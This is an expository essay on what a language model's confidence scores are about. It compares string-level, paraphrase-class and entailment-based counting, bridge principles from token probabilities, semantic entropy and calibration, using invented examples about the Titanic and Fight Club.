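# What proposition does a language model's confidence attach to?

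## Confidence, propositions and three ways of counting them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Researchers who evaluate such models often also report how confident a model is in a claim, for example that it is 80% confident that the *Titanic* sank in 1912. Attributing this kind of confidence is difficult, Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, because output probabilities belong to words and word fragments, while degrees of confidence belong to propositions. The proposition that the *Titanic* sank in 1912 can be worded in many ways, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding which words count as the same claim. Several rules are available, and they give different numbers for the same model.

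A proposition is what a sentence says. It can be true or false, and people can believe or doubt it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" have said the same thing. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains the scale through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed.

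One proposition entails another when the second must be true if the first is. For example, "the *Titanic* sank in April 1912" entails "the *Titanic* sank in 1912", but not the reverse. The entailment closure of a set of beliefs is the set together with everything those beliefs entail. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, which require that credence in a claim never exceed credence in anything the claim entails.

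Whether language models have credences is disputed. Keeling and Street think it plausible that they do but find the evidence inconclusive. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to speak of "generalized propositional attitudes", which a system could have without having a mind; on his account, even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees. Working out which proposition a confidence number is about does not require first settling whether models have minds. "Belief" can stand for whatever state plays the role a study assigns to it.

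### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, typically with example conversations and human rankings of its responses.

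A program produces an answer by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adding it to the text and feeding the longer text back into the network. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "In" has probability 0.14 as the first token, and "1912" is almost certain to follow it and end the answer, then "In 1912" has a probability of about 0.14.

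The user's settings affect the draw. The network first gives each token k a raw score x_k, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature T of 1, the more likely token has a probability of 0.73. At T = 0.5 it has 0.88, and at T = 2 it has 0.62. The network is the same in all three cases, and presumably so is anything it believes. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold p, so a very low p almost guarantees the same answer every time. Keeling and Street suggest T = 1, the usual value in training, and p = 1, which leaves every token in the draw. They add that these settings remove a distortion but give no positive reason to think that the spread of answers reveals a credence.

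### Four routes to a confidence score

A confidence score is the number that a method reports for a model, and it may or may not equal the model's credence. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response, asks it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that the proposed answer is correct, and divides the rating by 100. Small models tend to do this badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

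Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how well the answers agree. Keeling and Street use the example "Who directed Fight Club?" If 95 of 100 answers are "David Fincher", the method gives a confidence of around 95% that Fincher directed it. If 40 are, and the others name Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola, it gives around 40%. Researchers must first decide which answers count as agreeing, so the problem of propositions is easiest to see with this method.

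The probability of a single word can also serve as a measure of confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. Their score, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to the option "True". In a close variant, the researcher turns the claim into a yes-or-no question and reads the probability of "Yes". A bridge principle is any rule that turns probabilities of words into a credence in a proposition. The simplest one is that the credence equals the probability of "Yes".

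The remaining method looks inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a text, in order to read off some property such as truth. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard form:

p(correct | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the last token, training fits the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The labels in the training data determine what the output is a probability *of*. In that case the label was whether the answer was correct. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, instead trained probes to predict whether a model's ten sampled answers to a question would vary more in meaning than its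 answers to the median question.

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, agreement between samples and probes on five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two signals (0.086). Samples and probes agreed moderately in most conditions, which is less surprising because the probes had learned to predict the spread of the model's future answers. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and the ranking of methods varies between models. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence worked best for gpt-oss-20b, while probes were generally the most effective for the other two models tested. Some of the mismatch may come from noise or bad reporting habits, and some may arise because the scores are about different things. A stated number and P(True) concern the proposition that a particular answer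 is correct, while a probe like those of Ghosh and colleagues concerns how much the model's own answers will vary.

The usual test of such a score is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. For example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. We can measure calibration only after deciding which proposition the confidence is about.

### One question, a hundred answers

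Suppose someone asks a model "When did the *Titanic* sink?" 100 times, at temperature 1 and with no tokens excluded from sampling. The counts below are invented, and for simplicity we treat them as the model's exact probabilities.

| Answer | Count | Entails that it sank in 1912 | Entails that it sank in April 1912 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1912" | 28 | yes | no |
| "In 1912" | 14 | yes | no |
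| "April 1912" | 22 | yes | yes |
| "15 April 1912" | 16 | yes | yes |
| "1911" | 12 | no | no |
| "1915" | 8 | no | no |

The model's confidence in its leading answer depends on the partition, the rule that sorts strings into groups and counts each group as one proposition. A string is a particular sequence of words or tokens, so two different strings can mean the same thing. If every string is its own group, the leading answer is "1912", with a confidence of 0.28. "In 1912" then counts as a competing answer, with 0.14, although both answers give the same year.

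A paraphrase class is the group of all strings that say the same thing, by some stated test of sameness. On any reasonable test "1912" and "In 1912" go together as replies to this question, and the leading class has 0.42. "April 1912" stays outside because it says more. (Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings, relies on groups of this kind.)

The last way of counting uses truth conditions, or how things must be for an answer to be true, and what follows from them. If the ship sank on 15 April 1912, it sank in 1912. Four of the six strings therefore support the claim that it sank in 1912, which gets a score of 0.80. The groups are now nested, so "15 April 1912" counts towards claims about the day (0.16), the month (0.38) and the year (0.80). These scores do not sum to 1, and should not, because the groups overlap. Strictly, each claim has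 its own partition, into the answers that entail it and the answers that do not.

Scores of this last kind can never rank a claim above something it entails, because every answer that counts towards the stronger claim also counts towards the weaker one. Counting strings doesn't guarantee this ordering. If the model had given the full date 40 times and the bare year 20 times, a string count would have made it twice as confident of the day as of the year.

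The same difficulty shaped an early calibration experiment. Kadavath and colleagues obtained good calibration on multiple-choice questions when the model could see the lettered options and had only to pick a letter. They did not expect good calibration without visible options, because any answer has "paraphrases and specializations", such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The move from 0.28 to 0.42 comes from including paraphrases, and the move from 0.42 to 0.80 from including specializations. Lettered options avoid both problems, but the experimenter has to choose the propositions in advance.

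Philosophers have their own, older version of this disagreement. The received view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, is that a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. P then entails Q when every P-world is also a Q-world, which is the relation that the count of 0.80 uses. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this view they are all the same proposition, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 believes every theorem. Defenders of structured propositions avoid this by building propositions out of parts that correspond roughly to the parts of a sentence. Others conclude that the objects of belief are sentences, since a person can accept one sentence without noticing that another is equivalent to it. David Lewis suspected that the ordinary conception of a proposition may be "something of a jumble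 of conflicting desiderata", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him in discussing whether one kind of thing can fill all the roles that philosophers give to propositions.

### What the short answers leave open

Even if shares of answers track credences, the table shows only that the model's credence that the ship sank in April 1912 is between 0.38 and 0.80. The lower bound is 0.38 because the 42 answers that give only the year do not deny that it was April. A person who knows the date may say "1912" because the year seems to be enough, and a model may leave out the month for reasons that reveal just as little about its credence, such as post-training that rewarded brevity. The upper bound is 0.80 because the answers that rule out April 1912, "1911" and "1915", make up 0.20.

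The figure for the year has no such gap, because in this example every answer either entails that the ship sank in 1912 or excludes it. A single reply of "before the First World War" would create one. A researcher could try to remove the gap for April by asking directly whether the ship sank in that month, but the reply would be a new measurement that itself depends on how the question is phrased.

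### The wording of the question and the wording of the answer

Both the question and the model's reply can be phrased in different ways. The three ways of counting deal only with the wording of replies, since each sorts the replies to one fixed question.

A model's confidence can also vary with the wording of the question. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask the same thing, but that models can give different probabilities after each. Adding up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" combines replies that mean the same thing, but it doesn't remove this difference between questions. The way a confidence score is requested can also affect the score. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five verbal labels, the two sets of scores had a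 rank correlation of only 0.126.

Some apparent rewordings also change what the question asks for. "In what year did the *Titanic* sink?" asks for less than "When did the *Titanic* sink?", and a model would probably answer "1912" in most of the cases where it had said "April 1912". The probability of the leading string would rise well above 0.28 with no change in what the model believes about the ship. A fair test of question wording has to keep what the question asks for the same, and checking this requires a view about when two sentences express the same proposition.

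### Four views and what turns on them

There are four views about what a model's confidence attaches to. On the first, it attaches to strings, so the basic facts are the probabilities of particular answers, such as 0.28 for one and 0.14 for another. On the second, it attaches to paraphrase classes, and the bare claim about the year gets 0.42. On the third, it attaches to truth conditions and what they entail, and the model is 80% confident that the *Titanic* sank in 1912. On the fourth, it attaches to whatever proposition best makes sense of the model's behaviour as a whole, including how it answers related questions, what it infers, and what it does when a date matters to a task. Sorting the answers to a single question therefore can't settle which proposition that is. This fourth view descends from interpretationism in the philosophy of mind, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed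 for people and other creatures.

The choice affects results that researchers treat as measurements. The ship did sink on 15 April 1912, so 80 of the 100 answers are true. A model with a score of 0.28 therefore looks badly underconfident, and one with a score of 0.80 looks well calibrated, although the answers are the same. To detect a lie, researchers need to identify a belief that the statement contradicts. If the model tells a user "1911", the case for calling that a lie is much stronger if the model has a credence of 0.80 in 1912 than if it only prefers one string to another. Researchers who search for latent knowledge (information that a model has and uses but does not report) have to specify whether their probe responds to a sentence or to the proposition it expresses. Training that rewards a model for reporting its confidence honestly needs a target number, which for these 100 answers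 could be 0.28, 0.42 or 0.80.

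## First view: confidence attaches to strings of words

The simplest account is that a model's confidence is only about text. If a model gives "1912" a probability of 0.28 after "When did the *Titanic* sink?", then on this view it is 28% confident that this string comes next and has no degree of belief about the ship. Keeling and Street write propositions of this kind as "t succeeds s", where t is a token and s is the text before it. These are ordinary propositions about text, and they can be true or false.

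The best support for this view comes from how models learn. At each position in a training text, the training program penalises the network according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(t | s)

A network that gave the actual token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. Probability given to a synonym does not reduce the loss. If the network expected "In 1912" and the text continues with "1912", the program counts the prediction as wrong, although the year is the same.

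String probabilities also have exact values. Anyone with access to the network can calculate the probability of "1912" after a given question without judging whether two answers mean the same thing.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a philosophical argument that supports the same view, at least for base models. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The function of a base model's internal states is to predict the training text. If a simple but inaccurate picture of the world predicted that text best, a network that used it would be working properly. So even if a base model represents the world, its representations are not beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that later training for truthfulness can change this, although they admit that human raters reward what they believe to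 be true, which may not be close enough to the truth.

String-based scores are still used. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a paper on code written by language models, describes two of them: the lowest probability of any token in the output, and the geometric mean of all the token probabilities. Long strings have tiny probabilities even when each token is predictable, and the geometric mean corrects for this. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014, and their geometric mean is 0.8. However, the corrected score is no longer the probability that a particular string comes next, so it loses some of the exactness that makes the view attractive.

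### Forecasts of text and probabilities of events

How probable a sentence is depends on more than whether it is true. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, break the probability of a string s into parts:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

The sum runs over the possible messages m and over whether the writer expresses the message grammatically (g). P(m) is the probability that someone would express the message, which can be low for a true message and high for a false one. Hu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". They attribute this to how rarely people express messages about several moons.

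A model's confidence also depends on what people choose to write down. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. On the string view this isn't an error, because if "green" follows "the banana was" more often than "yellow" does, a good forecaster of text should give "green" the higher probability.

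The forecasting interpretation is harder to apply after post-training. Reward-based training scores individual responses, so reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best one, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model predicting a single toss maximises its accuracy by always answering "heads", so the ideal probability of that answer is 1, while the probability of the event is 0.6. The frequency of "heads" in ordinary writing may be a third number. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often confuse these quantities.

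It is then unclear what an assistant's token probabilities forecast. They give the chance that each token comes next in the assistant's own output, but only because the program uses them to draw that token. They can't be wrong about this, so they hardly count as a forecast. The string view therefore fits base models much better than it fits the assistants most people use.

### Competition between surface forms

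Choosing between answers by string probability can favor a worse answer when the better one can be worded in several ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied multiple-choice tests in which the model did not see the options and the researchers picked the option with the highest probability. One question asked what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option was "Whirlpool bath". The model could also express roughly the same idea as "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are much more common, and any probability assigned to those strings was unavailable to the listed one. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

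Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing out how common each answer is:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic lead-in)

The lead-in is a phrase such as "the answer is:", after which a rare string is improbable whatever the question was. "U.S. of A." can score well if the question makes it many times more likely than usual. This score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. On a set of elementary science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. The score can exceed 1, so it ranks answers but can't be a credence.

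They also tried to remove the competition altogether by reversing the questions. Instead of comparing "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because", they compared how probable "the bar closed" was after each reason. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" made the original continuation about 55 times less probable but hardly affected the reversed score. But overall, accuracy with raw probabilities rose on the reversed questions for four of the eight model sizes and fell for three, including the largest. Competition can badly distort particular comparisons, but this test doesn't establish that it caused most of the models' mistakes.

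A follow-up by Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that synonyms can change which answer ranks first only if they hold enough probability. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45 and "whirlpool bath" would still rank first. Showing the models lettered options and one worked example brought the probability on the listed answers close to 100% for all six models, so competition between synonyms is mainly a problem when a model has to answer without seeing the options. But removing that competition doesn't guarantee better answers, since two base models were most accurate with the format that put the least probability on the listed answers.

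A defender of the string view can accept all of this. "U.S. of A." is a less likely string than "Canada", so a model that ranks it lower is right about text, and it would be a mistake to treat that ranking as an opinion about populations.

### Three bridge principles

To get an opinion about the world out of token probabilities, researchers need a bridge principle. Keeling and Street examine three, each of which repairs a fault in the one before. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and finds these invented probabilities for the next token:

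| Next token | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Synonyms of "Yes" | 0.12 |
| "No" and its synonyms | 0.23 |
| "probably" | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle uses only the probability of "Yes" after s_X, a prompt that asks about the proposition X:

cr(X) = p(Yes | s_X) = 0.50

Synonyms defeat it. "Sure" and "absolutely" also affirm that Fincher directed the film, and nothing justifies counting one affirmative token and ignoring the others.

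The additive principle counts them all. If C_Yes is the set of tokens that mean yes, then:

cr(X) = Σ p(t | s_X), for t in C_Yes, = 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62

The problem now is that models also give some probability to irrelevant words (Keeling and Street suggest "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so the totals for yes and no add up to less than 1. Here they are 0.62 and 0.23, which leaves 0.15 unaccounted for. Hofweber and colleagues raise a similar objection about evasive answers. A model that usually replies that it can't discuss such matters would get a low score for every claim, even those it firmly believed.

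The normalised principle therefore compares yes only with no:

cr(X) = Σ p(t | s_X) for t in C_Yes / Σ p(t | s_X) for t in C_Yes or C_No = 0.62 / 0.85 = 0.73

Keeling and Street reject this too, because of words like "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". If we count "Yes" and ignore "triangle" because "Yes" expresses an attitude to the proposition, we must also count "probably", since it expresses one too.

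Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless define credence as the normalised ratio, and they deliberately leave out hedged answers. Ideally, a model should say "I am certain" only when its credence is very high, and checking whether it does requires a measure of credence that doesn't already depend on how often it says "I am certain". This is a good reason to keep *expressions* of confidence separate from confidence itself. Hofweber and colleagues suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as two claims, "p" and "I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first. This reading works less well for "probably", since someone who says that Fincher probably directed the film has not asserted that he did.

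### Giving hedging words a value

Another reply is to keep "probably" and assign it a number v, such as 0.7. "Yes" counts as 1, "No" as 0, and the credence is the average over all the tokens that express an attitude:

cr(X) = (0.62 + 0.10v) / 0.95

With v = 0.5 this gives 0.71, and with v = 0.9 it gives 0.75. Leaving the word out, as the normalised principle does, has the same effect as setting v to 0.73. The objection makes little difference here, but it matters much more for a model that hedges often. If "Yes" had 0.10, "No" had 0.02 and "probably" had 0.80, the normalised principle would give 0.83, based on only 12% of the probability. The average would be 0.63 if "probably" meant 0.6, and 0.89 if it meant 0.9.

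Keeling and Street's deeper complaint is that this mixes up how probable a word is with how much confidence the word expresses. A model that always says "probably" and a model that says "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time could both get an average of 0.7. But the first consistently expresses moderate confidence, while the second gives contradictory answers, so it is doubtful that they have the same attitude to the claim.

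Asking for a number makes the values less arbitrary, because we no longer have to guess what "probably" means. *ConfTuner* (2025) calculates the model's probability for each token that names a confidence level, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100. There are still two scales, the confidence a number states and the probability that the model produces that number. For example, a model might give "80" a probability of 0.6 and "60" a probability of 0.4. Keeling and Street object to relying on a single stated number because which number appears is partly a matter of chance. They allow that many reports clustered between 93% and 97% could plausibly indicate a credence of about 95%, since a person with that credence might also give slightly different figures on different occasions.

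### Averaging over equivalent questions

Even a perfect treatment of answers would leave the wording of the question. Suppose the normalised score is 0.73 after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and 0.61 after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" A bridge principle that uses only one of these prompts privileges it arbitrarily, and this is Keeling and Street's last objection. (How much wording changes scores in practice is a matter for later.)

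The obvious response is to average. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this in a survey of 28 models. They presented each moral dilemma in six forms, made from three question templates and two orders of the possible actions, and calculated:

p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(a | z(x)) p(z)

Here a is an action, x is the dilemma, Z is the set of question forms and p(z) is the weight of each form z. Scherrer and colleagues gave every form the same weight, but acknowledged that the analyst must choose the weights and that different weights can lead to different conclusions. The more recent *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also uses equal weights.

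With equal weights, the average depends on which phrasings the researcher includes. Our two questions about Fincher average 0.67. If the researcher adds four more variants of the second question, each with a score of 0.61, the average drops to 0.63, although the model has not changed. Weighting each question by how often people ask it would avoid this, but Scherrer and colleagues note that it is hard to model how a typical user would ask. It is also unclear why a phrasing's popularity should affect what a model believes.

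Averages can also hide instability. A model that scores 0.9 after one wording and 0.1 after another averages 0.5, and so does a model that scores 0.5 after both. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report consistency separately, and they say that models are hard to interpret when they are confident after each wording but inconsistent between them. Keeling and Street grant that averaging might help, but want an independent reason to think that the result tracks a credence. I think averaging is a reasonable way to reduce the influence of an arbitrary prompt, but it estimates how a model responds to a chosen set of questions, and we need a further reason to connect that estimate to what the model believes.

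All of this is consistent with the string view, because two questions are two different strings. "Yes comes next" is therefore a different proposition after each question, and the model can have a different credence in each proposition without inconsistency.

### Temperature and sampling

Temperature affects all three scores. To see how much, suppose that in the Fincher example the synonyms of "Yes" are two tokens with 0.06 each, that "No" has 0.20 and one synonym has 0.03, and that the remaining 0.05 belongs to a single token. Changing the temperature then gives:

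| Temperature | Simple | Additive | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Temperature changes the scores more here than the choice of bridge principle does, and restricting which tokens can be sampled can change them even more. With top-p sampling at p = 0.4, only "Yes" remains, and all three scores become 1. Top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens, has the same effect when k is 1.

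Recent work sometimes handles this problem by making an assumption. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines credence over groups of answers with the same meaning, and assumes that, at the temperature used for evaluation, the model gives answers in proportion to its credences. The paper acknowledges that if the resulting scores are incoherent, either the model's credences are incoherent or the assumption is false.

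The string view better explains why the usual training temperature of 1 is special, at least for base models. The probabilities at that temperature are the network's forecasts of text.

### Useful numbers without credences

Researchers who say "the model is 80% confident" may not mean to attribute a belief to it. Keeling and Street consider two deflationary readings of such statements, one of which treats them as shorthand for token probabilities. This reading would make sense if researchers only discussed which token comes next, but they also describe models as confident in claims about directors, dates and much else.

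The more promising deflationary reading is that the numbers are useful outputs, whether or not they reflect anything the model believes. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer needs a score that roughly matches how often such answers are right. A weather app's forecasts can be useful in the same way, even if the app has no beliefs about the weather.

Keeling and Street reply that this doesn't fit what researchers say they want. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, hope to train honest systems that faithfully evaluate "their level of confidence in their own knowledge and reasoning". Stephanie Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", and count this as a kind of dishonesty. Amanda Askell and colleagues say that it isn't enough for a model to imitate the answers of a humble expert. These warnings make sense only if the model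 has its own confidence, which the imitation could misrepresent.

This is good evidence about what these researchers mean, but it isn't evidence that models have credences, which Keeling and Street treat as a separate question. It also doesn't answer people who think researchers *should* speak differently. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Showing that researchers use such words literally only confirms that the usage he warns about exists. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe a broader group of deflationists who worry that such language leads to misplaced trust.

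The deflationary reading is adequate for many practical purposes, including deciding which answers a person should check. It is harder to defend when two models both output "70%" and are both right 70% of the time, but one is reporting its own confidence and the other is copying a well-calibrated expert. A deflationist has to deny this difference or explain it without mentioning what either model believes.

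## Second view: confidence attaches to paraphrase classes

A person who asks when the *Titanic* sank usually doesn't care whether the reply is "1912" or "In 1912". On the second view, a model's confidence attaches to the answer that both strings express. The probabilities of 0.28 for "1912" and 0.14 for "In 1912" therefore add up to a confidence of 0.42 in that answer.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the standard case for pooling probability across paraphrases. In most machine-learning tasks the possible outputs exclude one another, so an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. In free text, however, most outputs mean the same as many others. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about how to phrase its answer.

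Pooling only adds string probabilities, so for a base model 0.42 is still a forecast of text. The second view therefore still needs a bridge principle to get from that forecast to a credence about the ship. It contributes a claim about the unit of measurement, which is now the meaning of an answer. When pooled probabilities also match the rate of correct answers is a calibration question, discussed later.

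### Semantic entropy

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. It has five steps:

1. The researcher samples several answers to one question, usually ten.
2. A second model, the judge, reads two answers, each placed after the question, and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It then repeats the test in the other direction. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other.
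3. A program takes the answers in turn and compares each with the first member of every existing class. An answer that matches joins that class, and an answer that matches nothing starts a new one.
4. The program adds up the probabilities of the strings in each class: p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), for s in c. Here x is the question, s is a string and c is a class.
5. It calculates the entropy of the classes: SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x).

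Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 if every answer falls into one class, and it rises as the answers divide more evenly among more classes. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

The judge needs the question because short answers often mean little without it. For example, "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that the capital of France is Paris.

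For the 100 answers about the *Titanic*, the result depends on the partition:

| Partition | Classes | Share of the leading class | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every string separate | 6 | 0.28 | 1.71 |
| Strict paraphrase classes | 5 | 0.42 | 1.45 |
| Grouped by year | 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Strict two-way entailment gives the middle row, because "1912" doesn't entail "April 1912".

Entropy describes the whole spread of answers, not confidence in any one of them. The second view treats a class's share, such as 0.42, as the confidence in a proposition.

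### How well it detects wrong answers

Researchers usually test semantic entropy by checking whether it is higher when the model is wrong. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. On 8,000 trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.83 for the largest model, while entropy over strings, corrected for length, scored 0.80. The number of classes alone scored 0.79. The ten answers to each question fell into an average of 3.89 classes when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

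Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ran a larger test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), with five sets of questions and six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for string entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. A simpler version of semantic entropy, which replaces string probabilities with the share of sampled answers in each class, did about as well.

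Farquhar and colleagues tried to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets might name the correct mutation one time and a different one the next. If a model repeats the same misconception every time, its answers have a semantic entropy of 0 and the method doesn't flag them.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy was still the strongest single method on trivia and biomedical questions, but it reached only 0.702 on a harder medical set. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven datasets. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, which is close to guessing. In 39% to 99% of wrong-answer cases, depending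 on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one class, so the entropy was 0.

The comparison with 2024 isn't exact. Pawar and colleagues had at most 200 examples per dataset, and they grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) instead of by entailment. They also tested a graded measure that used the same similarities without forming classes, and it scored between 0.54 and 0.77. On summaries of financial texts, it raised the score from 0.49 to 0.75. So on that dataset, much of the failure came from the partition, which had merged answers that the similarities still distinguished. A score built from token probabilities did best on three of the seven datasets, though the confidence intervals of the leading methods overlapped. Evidently, the string probabilities that pooling treats as noise can contain useful information about errors.

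Small samples cause a further problem, because ten answers may miss some of the meanings a model would give. "1915" has a probability of 0.08 in the *Titanic* example, so ten answers would miss it 43% of the time. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the version based on shares of answers therefore underestimates semantic entropy. They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who estimate how many species a survey has missed:

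estimated number of meanings = k·n / (n − f)

Here n is the number of answers, k is the number of classes observed and f is the number observed only once. If ten answers fall into four classes, two of which are observed only once, the estimate is 5. McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with a second one based on entailment scores. On biomedical questions, the combination cut the mean squared error for one model, Gemma-2, from 1.64 to 0.78.

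Even a perfect error detector would not show that confidence attaches to paraphrase classes, since a useful score need not be a credence.

### Do other scores respect meaning?

The second view makes a more direct prediction about scores from other methods, such as stated confidence or probes. If these scores measure confidence in a meaning, they should be equal for answers that mean the same thing. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) call this property stability. They also measure sensitivity, the extent to which scores differ between answers with different meanings. Across 10 methods and 11 models, most methods were stable but were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

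This is weak support for the view, because a score that ignores the answer is perfectly stable. Xia and colleagues show this by simulating an estimator with access only to the difficulty of each question, so that it gave every answer to a question the same confidence. It had a stability of 1, a sensitivity of 0 and a calibration error of only 0.01. We would expect high stability with low sensitivity if many scores mostly reflect how hard the question is.

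Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, however. A model that is evenly split between 1911 and 1912 should have the same confidence in both, although the answers contradict each other. This model would fail the strict definition of sensitivity, which requires different scores for every pair of different meanings.

### When sameness isn't transitive

Sorting answers into classes requires an equivalence relation, which must be transitive: if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. The algorithm relies on transitivity when it compares a new answer with only one member of each class.

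Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not strictly transitive, because the judge sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. The classes can then depend on the order of comparison. Suppose a lenient judge accepts two answers whenever they differ by one step of precision. It matches "1912" with "April 1912", and "April 1912" with "15 April 1912", but it doesn't match "1912" with "15 April 1912". If each answer joins the first class it matches, the result depends on which of the 1912 answers the program happens to read first:

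| Read first | Classes among the 1912 answers | Share of the leading class | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "April 1912" | all together | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| "1912" | year and month together, full date apart | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| "15 April 1912" | month and full date together, year apart | 0.42 | 1.19 |

Each row uses the same answers and the same judge. A credence can't depend on the order in which a researcher's program reads a list, so at most one of these shares can be the model's confidence.

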